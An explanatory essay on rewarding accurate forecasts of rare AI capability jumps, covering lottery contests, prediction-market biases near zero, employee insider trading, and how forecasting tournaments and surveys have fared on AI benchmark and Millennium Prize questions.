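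NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* argues that people who overreact to signals make more extreme predictions, so they are more likely to be right when something extreme happens. Suppose a field has 90 careful forecasters and ten excitable ones. Each careful forecaster has a 2% chance of predicting a given capability jump. The excitable ones predict a jump 30% of the time, whether or not one is coming. When a jump happens, about two careful forecasters and three excitable ones will have predicted it. A funder who picks one of these five at random will probably pick someone with no skill.

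This is the forecaster's dilemma again, applied to careers instead of scores. However, the Wall Street Journal figures don't prove that the bold forecasters had poor judgement. Ottaviani and Sørensen list the newspaper's survey among the contests that rank forecasters against one another, so some of the bold forecasts may have been deliberate gambles. In either case, the remedy for a funder is to count how often a person predicted a jump that never came. Someone whose only bold prediction was right doesn't fit the excitable type, though one success is little evidence of skill.

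### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to pay everyone in proportion to a proper score. A sponsor with a fixed budget can use a version from Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, which pays each forecaster according to the gap between their own score and the average of the others. With $10,000 and 100 forecasters, each could receive

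$100 × (1 + own score − average of the others' scores),

where a score is 1 minus the Brier score. The payments always add up to $10,000.

One big prize attracts more attention than small payments. Witkowski and colleagues doubt that Netflix's contest to improve its film recommendations would have received as much news coverage without the chance to win $1 million. A single winner also saves the organiser the trouble of paying everyone.

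They therefore propose a lottery that keeps the single prize. It has the following steps for one question:

1. Every forecaster starts with the same chance of winning, 1/n, where n is the number of forecasters.
2. After the question resolves, the organiser gives each forecaster a score of 1 minus their Brier score.
3. The organiser takes the gap between each person's score and the average of the others, divides it by n, and adds it to that person's chance.
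4. The organiser draws the winner using those chances.

A forecaster's chance of winning now rises linearly with her score, so she maximises that chance by reporting her true belief. The table shows one forecaster's chance of winning when she and 99 honest rivals all believe the event has a 5% chance of happening.

| Her report | Best score wins | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 1% |
| 50% | 5% | 0.80% |
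| 0% | 95% | 0.9975% |

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest without a random element can make honest reporting strictly the best strategy. Such a contest has a finite number of possible results, but forecasters can report infinitely many probabilities, so some dishonest reports must do as well as honest ones.

The lottery's drawback is that accuracy hardly affects a forecaster's chance of winning. Among 100 people, even a perfect forecaster facing 99 very inaccurate ones has only a 2% chance. The reward for thinking carefully about rare events is also as small as under proportional payment. With a $10,000 prize, the forecaster in the table loses an average of 25 cents by saying 0% instead of 5%.

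For a contest with many independent questions, Witkowski and colleagues suggest awarding a point on each question by lottery and giving the prize to whoever collects the most points. With enough questions, the best forecaster will win, but the number needed may be very large. In *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021) show that fewer questions are enough than first proved, and propose another lottery that needs fewer still. In the new lottery, each person's chance of winning grows exponentially with their total score, but slowly enough that a single answer has little effect.

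The table applies the published formulas to 100 forecasters. It gives the number of questions that guarantees a 95% chance of picking someone whose average squared error, measured against the true probabilities, is within 0.1 of the best.

| Method | Questions |
|---|---|
| Best total score wins, if everyone were honest | 1,500 |
| One lottery per question, original proof | 18 million |
| One lottery per question, improved proof | 440,000 |
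| Exponential lottery | 170,000 |

These are worst-case guarantees, and real contests might need far fewer questions. But the standard of 0.1 is far too loose for rare events. On questions where the true chance is always below 10%, someone who says 0% every time has an average squared error below 0.01, so he would count as one of the best. The exponential lottery also makes honest reporting only approximately the best strategy. With these settings, a contestant might still gain by misreporting by up to one percentage point. That hardly matters for an election, but someone who believes the chance of a capability jump is 1% could report 0% or 2%.

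Sponsors of such contests would also have to give up the log score, despite its advantages for rare events. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no contest that gives forecasters an incentive to be honest can reliably favour those most accurate by the log score, because the score's penalties have no limit.

None of these lotteries gives people a reason to share information. Sempere and Lawsen suggest paying a group of forecasters according to the accuracy of their combined forecast, so that each member gains by helping the others. They also consider adding the crowd's score to each forecaster's own, but then the sponsor can't fix the total prize money in advance.

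Reputational incentives are harder to remove. A forecaster may care more about being known as the winner than about the money, and can enter several contests and publicise only the best result. Sempere and Lawsen suggest keeping winners anonymous, but concede that sponsors might then have to offer more money to replace the lost prestige.

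## Whether market prices near zero can be read as probabilities

Kalshi displays each contract's last price as a percentage, so a price of 3 cents appears as a 3% chance. For a football match or a close election, that reading is usually good enough. But near zero, an error of two or three cents can be several times as large as the true probability. Errors of that size are common, partly because people overpay for long shots and partly because betting against a long shot ties up a lot of money.

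### Long shots cost too much

Gamblers have long lost a larger share of their stakes on outsiders than on favourites. Economists call this the favourite-longshot bias, meaning that prices are too high for unlikely outcomes and too low for likely ones. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) looked for this bias in 313,972 Kalshi prices from 2021 to April 2025. They counted the Yes and No sides of each trade separately and used prices from no more than ten days before a market closed.

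Prices were informative overall, since events with higher prices happened more often. But people who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money. At that rate, a contract that costs 5 cents is worth about 2 cents. People who bought contracts for more than 50 cents made a small profit.

The average Kalshi contract lost about 20%, but traders as a group lost nothing before fees, because one trader's loss is another's gain. The average is so low because it gives a 3-cent contract the same weight as the 97-cent contract on the other side of the trade, and cheap contracts lose a large share of a small stake.

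The losses also depended on how people traded. Makers, who post an offer and wait, lost 9.6% on the average contract, while takers, who accept an existing offer, lost 31.5%. Bürgi and colleagues explain this with a model in which traders disagree moderately and slightly overestimate small probabilities. Takers hold more extreme views, so they accept worse prices, and only they paid fees in the period studied. Without the overestimation, the model predicts that makers earn their best returns on cheap contracts, but makers actually lost money on them.

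The bias appeared even in the fifth of contracts with the most money at stake. It was weaker in the first months of 2025 than in 2024, so it may be fading. Bürgi and colleagues suggest that professional investors have stayed away because the markets are small and the profits risky. Half of the contracts attracted less than about $9,000 in total, and makers who bought at 50 cents or more earned 2.6% on average, with a standard deviation of 33%. Traders may also not have known about the pattern. An earlier study by Berg and Rietz found no such bias on the Iowa Electronic Markets.

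Cutting every Kalshi price below 10 cents by 60% would have given roughly the right probabilities on average in this sample, which consisted largely of contracts on the weather, financial markets, politics, entertainment and economic statistics. The same correction is a poor guide to a single contract on a capability jump, because traders have no series of past results to learn from and could err in either direction.

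### Why nobody corrects the price

At 4% a year, a dollar earns about a tenth of a cent in ten days, so forgone interest can't explain much of the bias that Bürgi and colleagues found. But on a contract that runs for years, it can matter more than any other factor.

Suppose everyone knows an event has a 0.5% chance of happening within five years, and a savings account pays 4% a year. A dollar in the account grows to about $1.22 over those five years.

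- Someone who buys Yes expects to get back half a cent per contract after five years. Saving 0.41 cents would produce the same amount, so she gains only if the price is below 0.41 cents.
- Someone who thinks the price is too high buys No, which costs $1 minus the price of Yes. He expects to get back 99.5 cents. Saving 81.8 cents would produce the same amount, so he gains only if No costs less than that, which means that Yes costs more than 18.2 cents.

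Nobody gains by buying and holding either side at prices between about 0.4 and 18 cents, so a price of 10 cents can persist even if everyone knows it is 20 times too high.

Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, derive the general rule. If a dollar saved grows to g dollars by the time the contract pays, and the probability is q, nobody trades while the price is between

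q/g and 1 − (1 − q)/g.

The width of this band is 1 − 1/g, whatever the probability. The table shows the band for an event with a 0.5% chance at 4% interest.

| Time until payment | Lowest stable price | Highest stable price |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.50 cents | 0.6 cents |
| 1 year | 0.48 cents | 4.3 cents |
| 5 years | 0.41 cents | 18.2 cents |
| 10 years | 0.34 cents | 32.8 cents |

Traders can sell a contract before the deadline, which reduces the distortion somewhat. The top of the band falls as the deadline approaches, and a price of 10 cents is above it once about two and a half years remain. A trader who expects the price to drop before then can buy No early and sell at a profit. But she is betting on when other people will correct the price, and she may wait years.

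Under this rule, if a five-year contract trades at 2 cents, traders' beliefs could be anything from 0% to 2.4%. Anyone who put the probability above 2.4% would expect to gain by buying, and buying takes little money. The price is therefore better read as an upper limit on traders' beliefs than as an estimate of them, provided that people with money have looked at the question. At 10 cents, the upper limit is about 12%.

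When traders have different beliefs, the price tends to end up too high. Suppose a contract trades at 20 cents and traders want a 10% return by the time it pays out. Buyers drop out only if they think the probability is between 20% and 22%, while sellers drop out if they think it is between 12% and 20%. With fewer sellers left, the price rises.

Page and Clemen tested this on 1,787 contracts that had run for about a month or longer on Intrade, a former exchange. Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time, and political events at that price only 10.9% of the time. The bias was worse when more than 100 days remained. The evidence for their theory is weakest at prices very close to zero, which matter most for rare events. The theory predicts severe bias there, but the bias seemed to vanish. If savings earn 5%, nobody interested only in profit should sell a year-long contract for less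 than about 5 cents, yet people did. Page and Clemen suspect these traders enjoyed gambling or wanted to influence the price.

### The Jesus bond

Polymarket's contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025 is the clearest real case, because almost no trader can have thought the chance was more than negligible. Bettors put about $3.3 million on it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bet Against Christ’s Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026). For months, No cost around 96 cents. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, calculate that $1,000 of No at that price would earn about 4.2%, with the money locked up for most of the year. According to PBS's *What prediction markets don't want you to know*, insiders jokingly call the contract the "Jesus bond" because betting against it pays about as much as a US Treasury bond.

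Even if an event has no chance of happening, a Yes contract that would pay $1 in a year can trade at up to 3.8 cents before betting against it earns more than 4% interest.

This explains why nobody pushed the price down, but not why anybody paid 3 or 4 cents for Yes. In *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year*, the AI researcher Eric Neyman favours the explanation that Yes buyers expected No holders to need cash later. Protos' *Why Polymarket users are betting that Jesus Christ will return* traces this idea to a trader named Jesse Richardson. Someone who has locked up 97 cents in No may see a much better bet in November and sell at 95 cents to fund it. The price of Yes then rises to 5 cents, and whoever bought it at 3 makes a profit even though the odds of a second coming haven't changed.

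Neyman reports that in late October 2024, a contract on Kamala Harris winning Kentucky cost 0.3 cents, and he puts the true chance at 0.1%. On election day, the price rose to about 1.5 cents because traders wanted cash for other bets. Read as a probability, that price was about 15 times his estimate.

The 2026 version of the contract went wrong in another way. Edelstein (2026), in *When Derivatives Distort The Odds On Polymarket, Fake News Follows*, reports that the price of Yes stayed near 2.5 cents until Polymarket opened a second market on whether the first would be above 5% during a particular hour in February. People bought Yes in the first market to influence the second, and the price reached 4.7 cents. Polymarket then publicised the rise. When a contract is priced near zero, a fairly small amount of money can double its apparent probability, and a separate bet on that price gives people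 a reason to spend the money.

Gebele and Matthes show the problem extends well beyond one odd contract. They studied Polymarket contracts on which one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for at least a week. The longer traders had to wait for payment, the more the price understated how often the favourite won. Allowing for the cost of locked-up money removed 48% to 88% of this effect, depending on how they estimated the cost. Their average estimates of the return traders required ranged from about 3% to 7% a year.

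For rare events, using the same correction to estimate the true probability gives a result that depends almost entirely on the assumed return. For a contract with a year to run and Yes at 4 cents, the implied chance is 1.1% if traders require a 3% return and 0.16% if they require 4%. At 5%, the formula gives a negative probability.

### Paying interest on positions

An exchange can reduce this problem by paying interest on the money it holds. Kalshi pays 3.5% a year on cash and open positions to US customers with an average balance of at least $250. In the five-year example, a trader then gives up only half a percentage point a year compared with a savings account at 4%, and the band shrinks from 0.4–18 cents to roughly 0.5–3 cents. A price at the top of the new band is still six times the true probability. In the period that Bürgi and colleagues studied, Kalshi also allowed only whole-cent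 prices from 1 to 99, so no price could have shown a 0.5% chance.

Polymarket has offered a 4% return "to keep long-term pricing accurate", but only 13 markets were eligible in March 2026. They covered elections, national leaders and a ceasefire in Ukraine, but not AI. Gebele and Matthes point out that such a selective offer could backfire, because a trader can hold both Yes and No in an eligible market, collect 4% at little risk, and then demand a higher return before trading any contract that isn't on the list.

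Hardly any contracts with very long horizons have resolved since the exchanges began paying interest, so Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, simulated the effect of paying interest, with AI models as traders. The event they traded on had a true chance of 5% or 95%, and the contract paid after four days or two years. The traders could also put their money into a safe asset or a risky one.

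| | Four days, no interest | Two years, no interest | Two years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the final price | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Share of wealth in the market | 75% | 17% | 62% |

The longer horizon added an error of only 0.72 percentage points, when theory had predicted about six, and interest removed about 83% of it. Maresca concludes that earlier research may have overstated the problem. That could be true, but AI traders in other experiments have priced assets more rationally than people do, and the traders in this simulation had no better bets to save their money for. The simulation also didn't test probabilities below 5%, where even an error of 0.72 points would be serious.

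Real traders may want more than bank interest. Intrade paid it on balances above $20,000, but its long-term contracts were still biased. Page and Clemen suggest that the best traders are the hardest to keep in a long-term contract. Someone who makes 2% per trade can earn over 10% by making five quick trades in a row with the same money. Kalshi and Polymarket calculate interest on a position's current market value, so if a trader buys at 50 cents and the price falls to 25, her interest halves.

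A cheaper method works for questions with several mutually exclusive answers. If the answers are A, B and C, a No share on A and a No share on B together pay $1 whatever happens, plus another $1 if C happens. On some of its markets, Polymarket lets traders exchange such a pair for $1 in cash and a Yes share on C, which frees most of their money immediately. With n answers, this divides the distortion by up to n − 1.

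A sponsor could use this for a capability jump by asking in which of the next seven years it will happen, with "later or never" as the eighth answer. The 18-cent distortion over five years would shrink to about 2.5 cents per answer under Gebele and Matthes' formula. The seven distortions might still add up when someone sums the prices to get the chance of a jump within seven years.

### When the winner cannot spend the money

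Like other payments for accuracy, a contract on a catastrophe fails if nobody survives to collect, and interest doesn't help. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a catastrophe kills everyone by 2035. Nobody gains by buying and holding Yes, even someone who puts the chance at 30%, while buyers of No win whenever they survive to spend the money. The price would therefore be about the same whether traders thought the risk was 0.1% or 30%. People might still buy Yes hoping to sell it later to someone more frightened, but then the price reflects guesses about other traders' fear. One commenter on Neyman's post made the same objection to the Jesus contract, saying that people would probably stop using money if he did return.

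A less extreme event that still makes money worth less to the winner lowers the price somewhat, just as it lowers forecasts made for a prize. The price can also be too high. A programmer who expects to lose his job if there is a capability jump might pay more than the fair price for Yes, because the contract would pay when he needed money most. The buyer and seller can then agree on the probability and still trade at a price above it, as people do when they buy insurance.

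One proposed substitute is to pay the pessimist in advance. The optimist hands over $1,000 today, and the pessimist pays it back with interest if the world survives. In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 on these terms. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030.

Such a bet is in effect a loan, and the interest rate serves as the price. Suppose the pessimist would ordinarily borrow at up to 4% a year. The table shows the most she would agree to repay after five years on a loan of $1,000.

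| Her estimate of the chance of catastrophe | Largest repayment | Yearly interest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,217 | 4.0% |
| 0.5% | $1,223 | 4.1% |
| 10% | $1,352 | 6.2% |
| 50% | $2,433 | 19.5% |

A bet in which someone borrows money now and repays it later if there has been no catastrophe can reveal that she thinks catastrophe is quite likely, but it hardly distinguishes a probability of 0.5% from zero. The repayment differs by $6, and a lender who sees a 1% risk that she won't repay him will want $12 more to cover it. He could ask her to set cash aside as security, but then she couldn't spend it before the catastrophe, which is all she gains from the bet.

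We also can't infer the lender's beliefs from the loan. If the world ends, he loses the loan, but he would have lost his savings too. If the world survives, he gains from any repayment above $1,217. He should therefore accept the same terms whether he thinks the risk is tiny or large, so the interest rate can't combine both sides' estimates the way the price of an ordinary contract does.

### Employees who bet on their own companies

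A price near zero might be more believable if the people who would know about a coming event were free to buy. In AI, most of those people work at a few companies, and some have evidently been trading. OpenAI has dismissed an employee over bets on prediction markets, and analysts have flagged 77 positions around OpenAI events as possible insider trades. A flag alone is weak evidence, since among thousands of traders some will make a large, well-timed bet by luck.

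US prosecutors have charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google information security engineer, with using inside data to bet on what people were searching for, according to ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M* (2026). The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *Google工程師靠內部數據狂賺120萬美元 預測市場爆發內線交易危機* (2026) adds that he allegedly traded on Polymarket as "AlphaRaccoon" and made more than $1.2 million. Some of his bets were on which celebrities would appear in Google's annual list of top searches. Although Google is an AI company, the case does not concern AI.

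Police arrested Spagnuolo in May 2026. His lawyers asked the court on 2 September to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). A US soldier's upcoming trial in New York may show how far the law reaches. The soldier allegedly used classified information to bet on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the trial will have to address whether such contracts count as swaps, a type of derivative that US commodities law covers.

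The case for letting insiders trade is that they make prices more accurate. Suppose outsiders give a new model a 30% chance of launching this week, and an engineer knows that it will launch on Thursday. As she buys, the price rises towards $1, and anyone who sees it learns that a launch is likely. Hanson's argument that markets attract the people who know most applies especially well to her. If every employee could trade freely, a low price on the day before a possible launch would also be good evidence that no launch was coming.

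However, other traders have to lose the money that insiders win. Suppose a contract is worth 5 cents on public information. Half the people who trade it are insiders who know the answer, and the rest buy or sell at random. A market maker who sold Yes at 5 cents would lose money on average, because some of her buyers would know that the event is coming. To break even, she has to charge 13.6 cents for Yes and pay no more than 1.7 cents for it. An outsider whose research suggests a chance of 8% can't profit by trading at either price, so his research doesn't affect the price. If only a tenth of the traders are insiders, she can break even by buying at 4.1 cents and selling at 6 cents.

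Insider trading also breaches duties to employers, who have good reasons to keep launch plans secret. It can even affect the outcome: Page and Clemen cite work by Ottaviani and Sørensen on how a market gives participants a reason to manipulate events they can influence. For example, an engineer who has bet on a launch by Friday gains if her team skips a safety test that would have delayed it. Kalshi now requires traders in some sensitive markets to disclose where they work and has set up a whistleblower channel, according to 商傳媒. These rules probably protect outsiders, but they also exclude some of the best-informed traders.

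Allowing insiders to trade would probably add little to forecasts of distant capability jumps. An employee may know what her company will release next month, but not what it will be able to build in 2031. OpenAI's Olympiad result, for example, came from only a few months of work. Insiders help most in the last days before an announcement, when a warning is least useful to a sponsor who wants time to prepare.

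An employee who did see a jump coming years ahead could bet on it cheaply. If 10,000 Yes contracts were on offer at 2 cents each, she could buy them all for $200 and collect $10,000 years later. But few people would risk a well-paid job, and possibly prosecution, for a profit of $9,800.

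## What the record on AI questions shows

People outside the AI companies have forecast AI progress for prizes, fees, play money, real money and places on leaderboards, and many of their questions have now resolved. Most of these forecasters underestimated progress on technical tests. It is much harder to tell whether any kind of reward improved the forecasts, because the projects differed in their participants, questions and timing.

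### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, who went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They used reciprocal scoring only for dates after 2030.

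By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Four of them concerned standard tests of AI systems, known as benchmarks, and AI did better on all four than most participants had expected. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability that each group gave to the result that occurred:

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
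| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four questions in the table, but this is weaker evidence of superior judgement than it seems. On the Olympiad question, they gave the outcome less than four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The other three results add less evidence than three independent results would, because the same improvements in language models raised all the scores.

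Experts also expected more progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, but their forecasts there were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, whereas superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times too high and the experts' was 60 times too high. The experts may have done better on AI because they understood it better, or because they are more optimistic about technology in their own fields.

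Over all 38 questions, the best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, while educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but it didn't beat the trend formula either. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about improbable events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A formula that assumes no change can't predict a capability jump, yet it would have ranked above most of the participants. Overall accuracy on a set of questions like this is therefore a poor way to choose people to watch for jumps.

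Accuracy on the resolved questions didn't help the institute decide whose estimates of long-run risk to trust. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts put it at 9%.

A forecaster's record can also depend on who judges the outcome. The tournament counted Olympiad gold as achieved in July 2025, so anyone who had given it a 2% chance scored badly, but Polymarket traders who bet against it appear to have won.

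### Prizes on Hypermind

Forecasters in an earlier contest had underestimated progress on MATH. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a prediction platform that offered cash prizes for accuracy. Forecasters gave probability distributions for the best scores on four benchmarks in June of each of the next four years.

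By June 2022, two of the four results had fallen outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. They had expected a score of about 13% on MATH, but a Google model reached 50%, a level they hadn't expected until 2025. On MMLU they had expected 57%, and the result was 67.5%. Progress was slower than forecast on only one test, which measured whether image classifiers can withstand deliberate attempts to fool them. Steinhardt noted that the forecasters had still expected faster progress than he had.

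Prizes evidently didn't prevent a large error, though nobody knows whether the forecasters would have done worse without them. Participants in the 2022 tournament made their forecasts in the months after the surprising MATH result came out, and most of them again guessed too low.

### The AI Digest survey

Forecasters did much better in a survey that AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran for 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers with the organisers. The survey had 421 respondents, whose names appeared on a leaderboard. Most had found it through X or the site's newsletter, and about three-quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

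| | Starting value in the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
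| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters also judged their own uncertainty fairly well. About a third of them gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges contained it, but only 58% did for revenue.

The nearly perfect FrontierMath forecast of 40% is less impressive than it looks, because it combines guesses made before and after a jump in AI capability. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was around 30% too low before the announcement and around 10% too high afterwards. A sponsor who wanted warning of the jump would have cared only about the earlier forecasts.

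The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise, 65% for the models' ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three rose. The average Brier score of these forecasts was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. On the weapons question, many respondents argued that AI wouldn't devise new kinds of threat. They seem to have given too little weight to the other way to meet the criteria, which was helping someone with only basic training create a known kind of threat. A fourth question, on persuasion, couldn't be scored because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework.

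Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate on the benchmarks than those who expected it later (p = 0.39). As in the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy gave little reason to prefer either side's longer-term forecasts.

### LEAP's results so far

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey, comes closest to a standing system of paid AI forecasts. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), experts receive $2,000 for a full year of about twelve surveys, or about $167 per survey, and superforecasters receive $1,000. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster 90, so the fee alone comes to about $227 an hour for experts and $56 for superforecasters. These hourly figures are too high for anyone who did research elsewhere, because the timer stopped when people left the survey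 page.

LEAP also ties rewards to proper scoring rules. Murphy and colleagues point out that many earlier surveys of AI researchers paid people the same however accurate they were. But the reward for accuracy on questions that resolve in 2030 or 2040 is years away.

The panel had 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public in its first three surveys. People from leading AI labs made up 18% of the experts invited but 8% of those who answered. The institute gives lab employees' answers extra weight to correct for this, but weighting cannot recover what those who didn't answer knew.

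Few LEAP questions have resolved, but AI has already passed several of the forecasts. The table combines figures from Murphy and colleagues, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, and a comparison in Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd writes about AI and is a member of the panel.

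| | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 75% by 2030 (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | 14% in 2026 (median expert) | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Passed in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
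| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The coding result is less reliable than the others because the test had only 15 problems, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out. The 33% meant five correct answers, and the experts' 14% meant about two.

Todd's forecasts were higher than most but still too low on both FrontierMath and the coding test. He gives two reasons. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the faster and slower trends. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. Steady progress tends to multiply a low score, so going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as from 10% to 20%, and someone who expects the same gain in points each year will guess much too low. Neither mistake seems to come from a lack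 of effort, so a larger reward probably wouldn't have prevented them.

Not everyone underestimated AI. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described extremely fast progress. Two of its creators, Lifland and Kokotajlo, found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the pace they described. They later raised the figure to about 75%. They had only their reputations at stake. Todd adds that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now.

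LEAP has also begun to repeat its questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the first repeated question, originally asked in summer 2025. Repeats should eventually show whether forecasters whose estimates were too low are correcting them.

### The Millennium Prize question

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for each of these seven mathematics problems since 2000, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture.

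In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave 10% for 2027, 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. Experts disagreed widely about 2030, with a quarter giving at least 50% and another quarter giving 10% or less.

Forecasters with high estimates often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was a year or a year and a half from solving one of the Millennium problems. Those with low estimates tended to ignore or dismiss his claim. They argued that Olympiad problems can be solved with known techniques in an afternoon, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career and may need new concepts. Many also pointed to the base rate of one solution in 25 years.

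That base rate implies about a 19% chance that anyone, human or AI, would solve another problem by the end of 2030, which is almost the same as the experts' forecast for AI. But Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, noted in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that the problems were about 100 years old on average. One solution in seven problems over 100 years would imply a chance of only about 5% for the remaining six. Mayland's own forecast for 2030 was 40%, and Hassabis' statement influenced it most.

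On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the equations can sometimes "blow up". According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company began work on 1 September after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. Its AI agents had a solution after 88 hours, and producing a computer-checked proof took another 17. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reported that AI-assisted work had produced solutions to several of the problems by December.

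Most forecasters expected the proof much later than it came. Todd had given a 7% chance of it happening by the end of 2027, which he calls "woefully off". He also cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would solve a problem of this kind around 2054.

### A correct prediction that may lose

Under LEAP's question, a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute recognises the solution. Before it does, a suitable outlet has to publish the solution, at least two years have to pass, and mathematicians around the world have to accept it. Since OpenAI announced its solution in September 2026, the institute can't recognise it before late 2028. Unless some earlier work qualifies, the question about 2027 will resolve No, even though AI solved the problem more than a year before the deadline.

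Mayland found the Clay Institute's two-year rule and answered 2% for 2027. He said this let him "extremize in a way that will reflect well on my Brier score". If the question resolves No, he will score 0.0004, the median expert 0.01 and Todd 0.005. Someone who correctly foresaw the proof but overlooked the rule and answered 90% would score 0.81. The scoring rule would be working as intended by rewarding Mayland for reading the institute's regulations, but a sponsor who wanted to know how fast AI was improving would learn nothing from his 2%.

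The answer for 2030 is hard to interpret for the same reason. Suppose one expert thought there was a 40% chance of a proof in time and a 50% chance that the institute would then recognise it by the deadline. Another thought there was a 20% chance of a proof and was sure the institute would recognise it in time. Both would answer 20%, even though the second expert expected much less of AI.

It is still uncertain how the 2030 question will resolve. Seven years passed between the publication of the proof of the Poincaré conjecture and the award. LEAP also requires five specialists to agree that AI's contribution was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". They seem likely to agree in this case, but many respondents interpreted "substantially assist" more loosely or more strictly than this.

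### Prices and forecasts on the same event

Other platforms asked similar questions before the proof. Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* used play money, and Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) used points and reputation. Kalshi had real-money contracts on when the Clay Institute would next award a prize, whoever solved the problem. Octagon AI, a site that analyses market prices, recorded these contracts in early 2026.

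| | Date | Probability | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, by 2030 | August–September 2025 | 20% | The Clay Institute recognises a solution that AI found or substantially helped to find |
| Manifold, before 2030 | July 2025 | 31% | AI produces the whole argument, with peer review or official acceptance |
| Metaculus, before 2030 | August 2025 | 27% | An AI working independently solves a problem, and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the result |
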